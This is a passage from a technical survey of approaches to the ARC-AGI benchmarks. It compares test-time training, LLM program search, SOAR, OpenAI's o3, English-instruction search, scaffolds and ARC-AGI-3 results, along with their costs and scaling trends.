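Test-time training was clearly ahead under Kaggle's limits. MindsAI scored 55.5% on the private set but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The next two teams scored 40%.

The ARChitects also trained on each puzzle, but they chose answers differently. Their system searches for every output grid that the model gives a probability above a set threshold. It then computes each candidate's probability under many rotations, reflections and recolourings, and multiplies the results. A wrong grid may look likely in one version of the puzzle, but a single very low probability is enough to give it a low score. A later version of the system solved 71.6% of the public set at a cost of about 2 cents per puzzle, which buys a little over three minutes on one consumer graphics card at the price Franzen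 and colleagues assume.

Program sampling loses more accuracy when computation is limited. To fit the Kaggle limits, Li and colleagues dropped test-time training and cut the number of programs from 20,000 to a few hundred. Induction then solved only 14% of the public set and 4% of the private set, where the whole system scored 19%. Greenblatt's straight-line fit would also predict a large loss from a cut of that size.

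### Test-time training and Berman's search compared

The MIT and Cornell teams submitted their combined system to ARC-AGI-Pub, where it came second to Berman.

| | Berman | MIT and Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts to the puzzle | the programs in the prompt | the weights, through one adapter per puzzle |
| How it checks an answer | runs programs on the demonstration pairs | votes among predicted grids, and runs programs |
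| What it needs | paid access to Claude | open models and 400,000 synthetic puzzles |
| Semi-private set | 53.6% | 47.5% |
| Public set | 58.5% | 62.8% |

Running a program on the demonstration pairs is a stronger check than taking a vote among predicted grids. Li and colleagues found that only about 9% of the programs that reproduced every demonstration pair gave a wrong test output, and for about half of these puzzles a majority vote would still have picked the right answer. A vote among grids shows only that the model gives the same answer when the puzzle is presented in different ways, and the model can be consistently wrong.

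Berman needed far less preparation than the Cornell team because he used Claude without any extra training on puzzles. The Cornell team wrote 160 programs by hand and had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini vary them to make most of its synthetic puzzles. But Anthropic had already paid for Claude's training, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar puzzles that training included.

Test-time training is much cheaper for each new puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 100 puzzles. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is 24 cents per puzzle, excluding the cost of the synthetic data, the initial training and the sampling of programs. Berman could spend up to $20 per puzzle on average. ARC Prize was surprised that the best scores on its two leaderboards were so close, even though ARC-AGI-Pub allowed a thousand times the budget.

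Berman leads the MIT and Cornell entry by about 6 points on the semi-private set and trails it by about 4 on the public one. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, his lead there could easily be chance. The MIT and Cornell entry's 15-point drop from the public set to the semi-private one is harder to attribute to chance, since it is nearly three standard errors. It would also break ARC Prize's current 10-point rule.

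The system's lower semi-private score more likely comes from fitting the public puzzles too closely than from a difference between the sets. Its developers had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, so the semi-private result is the better guide to how it would do on new ones. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles differ more from what their system had learned, and ARC Prize has warned that the sets may not be equally difficult. But a harder semi-private set should have lowered everyone's scores, and Greenblatt's was a point higher there.

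ARC Prize also verified the result only for test-time training combined with Cornell's program writer, not for test-time training alone. Berman's entry, by contrast, seems to be purely inductive, since he describes only programs. ARC Prize's report on the 2024 contest nevertheless classes it as a mix of induction and transduction.

### Training a model on its own search

The two approaches can also be combined by searching for programs and then training the model on the results. Berman suggested running his search thousands of times and fine-tuning a model on the correct results. In *05 Solution Summary*, Kaggle runner-up Guillermo Barbadillo (ironbar) also set out to combine test-time training with program search in 2025.

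Pourcel and colleagues built such a system, called SOAR, around the search described in the previous section. Correct programs are rare, so SOAR also learns from failures. A program that fails its own puzzle still solves the puzzle made by replacing the real outputs with the program's outputs. In the example puzzle, the rows-only program leaves blue cells in pair 1 spread along their row, so the new puzzle's output for pair 1 shows them that way. SOAR trains on up to 50 of these new puzzles, with their programs, for each original puzzle. Half come from the best programs and half from the worst. It also trains separately on revisions that turned a wrong program into a right one.

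After several rounds of search and training, the 7B model's score on the public set rose from 14.25% to 36.25%, and the largest model's from 26.25% to 45.5%. SOAR's overall score of 52% came from a vote across all five trained models. More computation alone does not explain the gain, because the 7B model without this training still did far worse when allowed about 12,600 programs per puzzle, enough to match the computation used in one round of SOAR.

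But the small models also learned from other models. The 7B model reached 19.9% when Pourcel and colleagues trained it on its own search results, and 33.0% when they trained it on results from all five models, most of them larger. Two more rounds on the test puzzles, without their answers, added the last 3 points. This final step, the only part of SOAR that is test-time training, added 3 to 5 points for the other models. Most of SOAR's gain therefore came from training the models before the test.

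### Controlled comparisons

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025), Ouellette compared program search and test-time training on puzzles built from operations he chose. The systems learned 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid or shifting it one cell to the right. He then tested them on seven new tasks made from the same kinds of operations, such as a flip followed by a shift, allowing three minutes per puzzle.

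Ouellette's own program search solved 80% of the test puzzles, and test-time training solved 10%. His search writes programs in a small purpose-built language and runs each instruction before choosing the next, whereas in Berman's method, Claude wrote a whole Python function before seeing any result. Ouellette also tried an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary programming system, with GPT-4.1 mini. This is much closer to Berman's method, and it solved only one of the seven tasks. On another, it found the colour change but never the movement that the task also required.

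The 10% is also unusually low for test-time training, because Ouellette had removed the language model's original training and some of the flips and rotations. With both restored, the model solved 90% with test-time training and 50% without it. However, some of the restored transformations revealed test tasks. For example, flipping a shift to the right produces a shift to the left, which was one of the supposedly new tasks. Ouellette concluded that test-time training mostly brings out what a model has already learned, and found no good evidence that a model can use it to learn a new kind of task at test time.

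A later experiment suggests that conclusion is too strong. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained two small neural networks on ARC-AGI-1 with different amounts of training before and during the test. VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, solved up to 35.5% of the public evaluation puzzles with no earlier training. It started each puzzle from random weights and learned only from transformed copies of that puzzle's demonstration pairs, so it had no earlier knowledge to bring out. Earlier training on the public training puzzles raised its best score only to 40%. The other network, TRM, benefited much more from earlier training, which raised its score from 19.6% to 37.5%.

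More training at test time helped both networks in every comparison. Showing them about 20 times as many examples per puzzle typically added 5 or 6 points. If the gain were spread evenly, each doubling of the examples would add a little over 1 point, less than half of what Greenblatt gained by doubling his samples, though the models were very different. The extra examples also raised VARC's time per puzzle on one A100 from two or three minutes to almost half an hour.

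## More search or a better model

Greenblatt and Berman both solved more puzzles when they sampled more programs, but people disagreed about what this meant. Greenblatt took it as evidence that language models learn from the examples in a prompt. ARC Prize pointed out that brute-force search improves in much the same way. Berman thought that scaled-up search might lead to general intelligence, but doubted it could do so alone, because most problems have no easy way to check an answer.

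### What Greenblatt, ARC Prize and Berman inferred

Greenblatt was responding to Chollet, who had said that models such as ChatGPT are "basically frozen at inference time" and so learn nothing while answering. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he listed three claims and argued that his score forces people to give up at least one of them:

1. Solving half of the puzzles requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
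2. Picking from about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
3. Current language models never learn while answering.

He accepted the first two and rejected the third. He accepted the second because picking from 6,000 programs works only if the model's proposals are already close to the right one. Six thousand random Python programs would solve nothing. A choice among 6,000 options carries less information than three random letters of the alphabet, while even the short function for the example puzzle is several hundred characters long. Nearly all the information in a correct program therefore came from the model.

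It is less certain that the model got this information from the demonstration pairs, since it could already have known what solutions to grid puzzles tend to look like. One could test this by hiding the pairs and counting how many programs were still correct. Probably very few would be, because every puzzle has its own rule, so Greenblatt's conclusion seems sound. He added that GPT-4o learns much less competently than a person, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples.

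Greenblatt also gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise ARC-AGI scores. If such a model also had much better vision, he gave his own method a 60% chance of beating typical crowd workers, who he guessed would score perhaps 70% on the public set, and a 30% chance of reaching 85%. He gave three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and permission to fine-tune GPT-4o a 70% chance of beating the crowd workers and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. But he warned that work on ARC-AGI could raise scores massively without helping on more realistic tasks. He preferred benchmarks that test whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers.

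ARC Prize discussed Greenblatt's scaling curve in September 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It noted that any brute-force search also needs exponentially more attempts for steady gains, and that such searches can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without AI. It estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, which would be impractical, and added that people consider only a handful of possible solutions.

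Greenblatt could accept all of this. A clever proposer and a blind one can produce curves of the same shape, but the clever one needs fewer attempts to reach a given score. The disagreement was over whether ordinary progress in language models would reduce the number of attempts needed or whether that would take new ideas.

Berman wrote in December 2024 that scaling test-time compute might be how artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerges. He thought that language models only imitate deduction, by producing words that sound right, but that searching through many such guesses might substitute for actual deduction. Such a search needs a way to tell which guesses are good. On ARC-AGI, a program can be tested by running it on the demonstration pairs, but no similar test exists for whether an argument is sound. A model trained to judge arguments would also be guessing, so a verifier for general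 intelligence might have to be generally intelligent. He concluded that test-time compute alone would probably not be enough and that a new architecture might be needed.

### OpenAI's o3

About two weeks after Berman's record, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 beat it by 22 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. On the public set, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%.

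Greenblatt's projections show how large this change was. He estimated that his method would need about 2 million samples per puzzle to reach 70% on the public set with GPT-4o. With six samples, o3 passed 80% using about 280,000 tokens per puzzle, which is fewer tokens than the number of whole programs GPT-4o would have needed to generate. The 2 million figure is a long extrapolation, and a token from o3 may take more computation than one from GPT-4o, but these uncertainties would have to be enormous to close the gap.

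More search also helped o3, but not by much. Going from six samples to 1,024 took about 172 times as much computation, or 7.4 doublings, and added 11.8 points on the semi-private set. That is 1.6 points per doubling, about half of Greenblatt's rate, though gains shrink as a score nears 100%.

ARC Prize had been calling for new ideas and thought that o3 contained one, writing that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, each of which acts as a program written in ordinary language. If so, o3 is both a better model and a way of spending more computation per puzzle, because its training made long reasoning productive. Long reasoning had achieved much less in September, when o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took over ten times as long.

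Part of o3's score may also have come from training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. These scores are still close to Greenblatt's 43% and Berman's 53.6%, and the model got them without a search built around it. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored no higher than 3% on either setting, so its skill at the first set of puzzles barely carried over to harder ones in the same format.

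Greenblatt's 80% forecast came true within months, if o3 counts as the next generation. His conditional forecasts are harder to judge because ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists no run of his pipeline with a later model.

### Berman's switch from Python to English

In September 2025 Berman took first place again, this time on ARC-AGI-2. His new system kept the evolutionary search but replaced Claude with Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, and evolved English instructions instead of Python functions. For the example puzzle, an instruction might be "extend each blue cell down its whole column, then extend each red cell along its whole row, painting over any blue".

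In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a system in which Grok-4 first writes 30 instructions. If none of them solves all the demonstration pairs, the model revises each of the best five once. If that fails too, it gets the five best instructions in one prompt and writes five new ones, for a maximum of 40. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%, at a cost of $3,648 for 120 puzzles, or about $30 each.

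Berman called the system 25 times as efficient as the o3 preview, which he priced at $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize has since lowered its estimate for that o3 run to $26 per puzzle, which makes Berman's system about three times as efficient.

Berman dropped Python because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context and on recognizing loosely defined patterns. A person can describe such a rule in a sentence or two, but the code for it tends to be long and to break on small variations. Eric Pang, the developer ctpang cited earlier for his cost estimates, still scored 26.0% for $476 in total by evolving a growing library of Python programs. He solved about four fewer of the 120 puzzles than Berman, a gap that could be chance, at roughly an eighth of the cost.

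English instructions also make checking less reliable. A Python interpreter runs code exactly as written every time. To test an English instruction, Berman has a model apply it to each demonstration input and compares the result with the known output. A correct instruction can fail because the model paints a wrong cell. If the model applies a correct instruction without error nine times out of ten, the instruction passes a puzzle with three demonstration pairs only 73% of the time. An incomplete instruction can also pass. If it doesn't specify which colour goes on top, the model may happen to choose correctly on the demonstration pair and incorrectly on the test.

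ARC Prize had raised a similar concern about o3, noting that another model has to judge programs written in ordinary language and may judge badly on unfamiliar problems. Berman's system is better grounded because it still compares every output grid with a correct answer, which leaves only the step from instruction to grid uncertain.

The switch to a reasoning model also made pooling harder. Grok-4 writes so much reasoning that prompts with more than two instructions often exceeded its token limit, and the longer prompts sometimes made its reasoning worse.

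### Berman's revised view

By then Berman had spent months training large models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. He no longer wrote that models might need a new architecture. He argued that ordinary training teaches a model which words sound correct, while reinforcement learning teaches it which words *are* correct and so pushes it towards logical consistency.

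Among more than 100,000 records of models working on ARC puzzles, he still found cases where a model reasoned for 20 minutes and then confidently described an obviously lopsided object as symmetrical. He calls such failures "dead reasoning zones". He thinks they occur because models learn to reason separately in mathematics, code and other subjects, with only partial transfer between them, and he proposes training the general skill of reasoning itself. In Roko's Basilisk's *Why ARC Is Still One Of The Hardest Tests for AI*, a 2026 newsletter interview, he attributed much of the recent progress to models learning from their own reasoning, and thought systems much closer to AGI were plausible within five to ten years.

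Reinforcement learning still needs a verifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, but during training instead of when the model answers. Training on checkable questions helps with uncheckable ones only if it improves the model's reasoning in general, and Berman himself says that this transfer is incomplete. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in *ARC Prize 2025*. They consider a type of task reliably automatable with current methods if the model's training covers the relevant knowledge and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal.

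### Fewer candidates, more computation in each

From 2024 to 2025, the number of candidates per puzzle fell from thousands to 40 or fewer, while scores rose.

| System | Candidates per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | probably 2,048 or more | limit of $20 on average | 43% |
| Berman, 2024 | up to about 450 | limit of $20 on average | 53.6% |
| o3 preview, less compute | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
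| o3 preview, more compute | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |
| Berman, 2025 | up to 40 | $8.42 | 79.6% |

These counts are a poor measure of computation, because a reasoning model uses far more of it per candidate. Each of o3's samples was about 56,000 tokens long. Reasoning length also varies enormously between models. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while its Deep Think version used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

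Checking adds to the cost of Berman's 2025 system. Running a Python function costs almost nothing, but applying 40 instructions to three demonstration pairs takes about 120 more model calls. At $30 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, each instruction cost at least 76 cents, including its share of the checking. By comparison, Pang's estimate for Berman's 2024 system implies about 6 cents per program.

Berman's 2025 system scored 26 points more than his 2024 one, and the table shows that it cost no more per puzzle, so higher spending can't explain the gain. This doesn't prove that he used less computation, because prices per token differ between models and change over time.

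### Scaffolds on stronger models

Scaffolds remained useful as models improved. Berman reported that the best language models scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2 when he built his English-language system. Grok-4, the model he used, could have scored at most 16% by itself, so his search added at least 13 percentage points.

A cleaner comparison came late in 2025, when ARC Prize verified a scaffold from the company Poetiq that repeatedly generates, checks and improves solutions using Gemini 3 Pro. According to Chollet and colleagues, the scaffold raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Both runs used the same model, so the 23-point gain came from the scaffold and the computation it used. The cost rose 38-fold, or 5.3 doublings, so the gain was about 4.4 points per doubling. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.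 Without the scaffold, that model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, the best verified result for a commercial model at the time, according to ARC Prize (2025).

Newer models then passed these scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scaffolds have thus tended to reach a given score some months before models reached it without them.

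Small systems also improved quickly. In the 2025 Kaggle contest, the winning entry scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at $0.20 per puzzle, mainly through test-time training. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%. All the winning systems can run offline, so they do not need access to a commercial model such as Astra.

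### Training on similar puzzles

Some of this progress may reflect familiarity with ARC puzzles. The puzzles store colours as numbers, and ARC Prize's test prompt doesn't mention the benchmark or its colours. Yet Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the correct codes. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training, perhaps by accident, and that this probably helps the model, though they can't measure how much.

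A model can learn the colour codes without seeing the semi-private answers, which were never published. But a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may need to infer less from the demonstration pairs. Comparing public and semi-private scores was a useful check on Greenblatt's entry, but it would not reveal this effect, because such training raises both scores. Berman said in 2026 that he was unsure how directly AI companies train on ARC, and thought it harder to optimize for than most benchmarks.

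This complicates any comparison between 2024 and 2026. If companies trained their models on many ARC-like puzzles, some of the work that Greenblatt's search did for each puzzle has moved into training. Pourcel and colleagues did this openly when they trained models on the results of their own searches.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) notes that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

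In the standard setup described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
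| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. On games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens. The adapted setup probably helps because the model doesn't have to rediscover what it has already worked out. This scaffold works very differently from the searches of 2024, which used extra computation to improve accuracy.

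In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credited GPT-6 Astra's score to its scaffold, or "harness". The setup accounts for 37 points of that score. But the adapter supplies no knowledge of the games and no search procedure, and the model still scored 62.7% without the adapter, compared with launch scores of under 1%. Running older models with the same kind of adapter would show how much it helps weaker models.

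Several ARC-AGI-3 systems also returned to executable code. Sergey Rodionov's agent writes a Python model of each game, checks it and uses it to plan. He reports that it scored 99.0% on the public games in July 2026, at a cost of $400. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote small programs to predict what a game would do and compared the predictions with what happened. These systems can check a program against past moves, as Greenblatt did with demonstration pairs, because a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

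Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the model's use of explicit symbolic rules, which he had long advocated, but denied that the result proved AGI. He expected such models to do best where answers can be checked and to struggle with open-ended work. That fits Mowshowitz's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what a user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but Greenblatt warned about this kind of gap in 2024.
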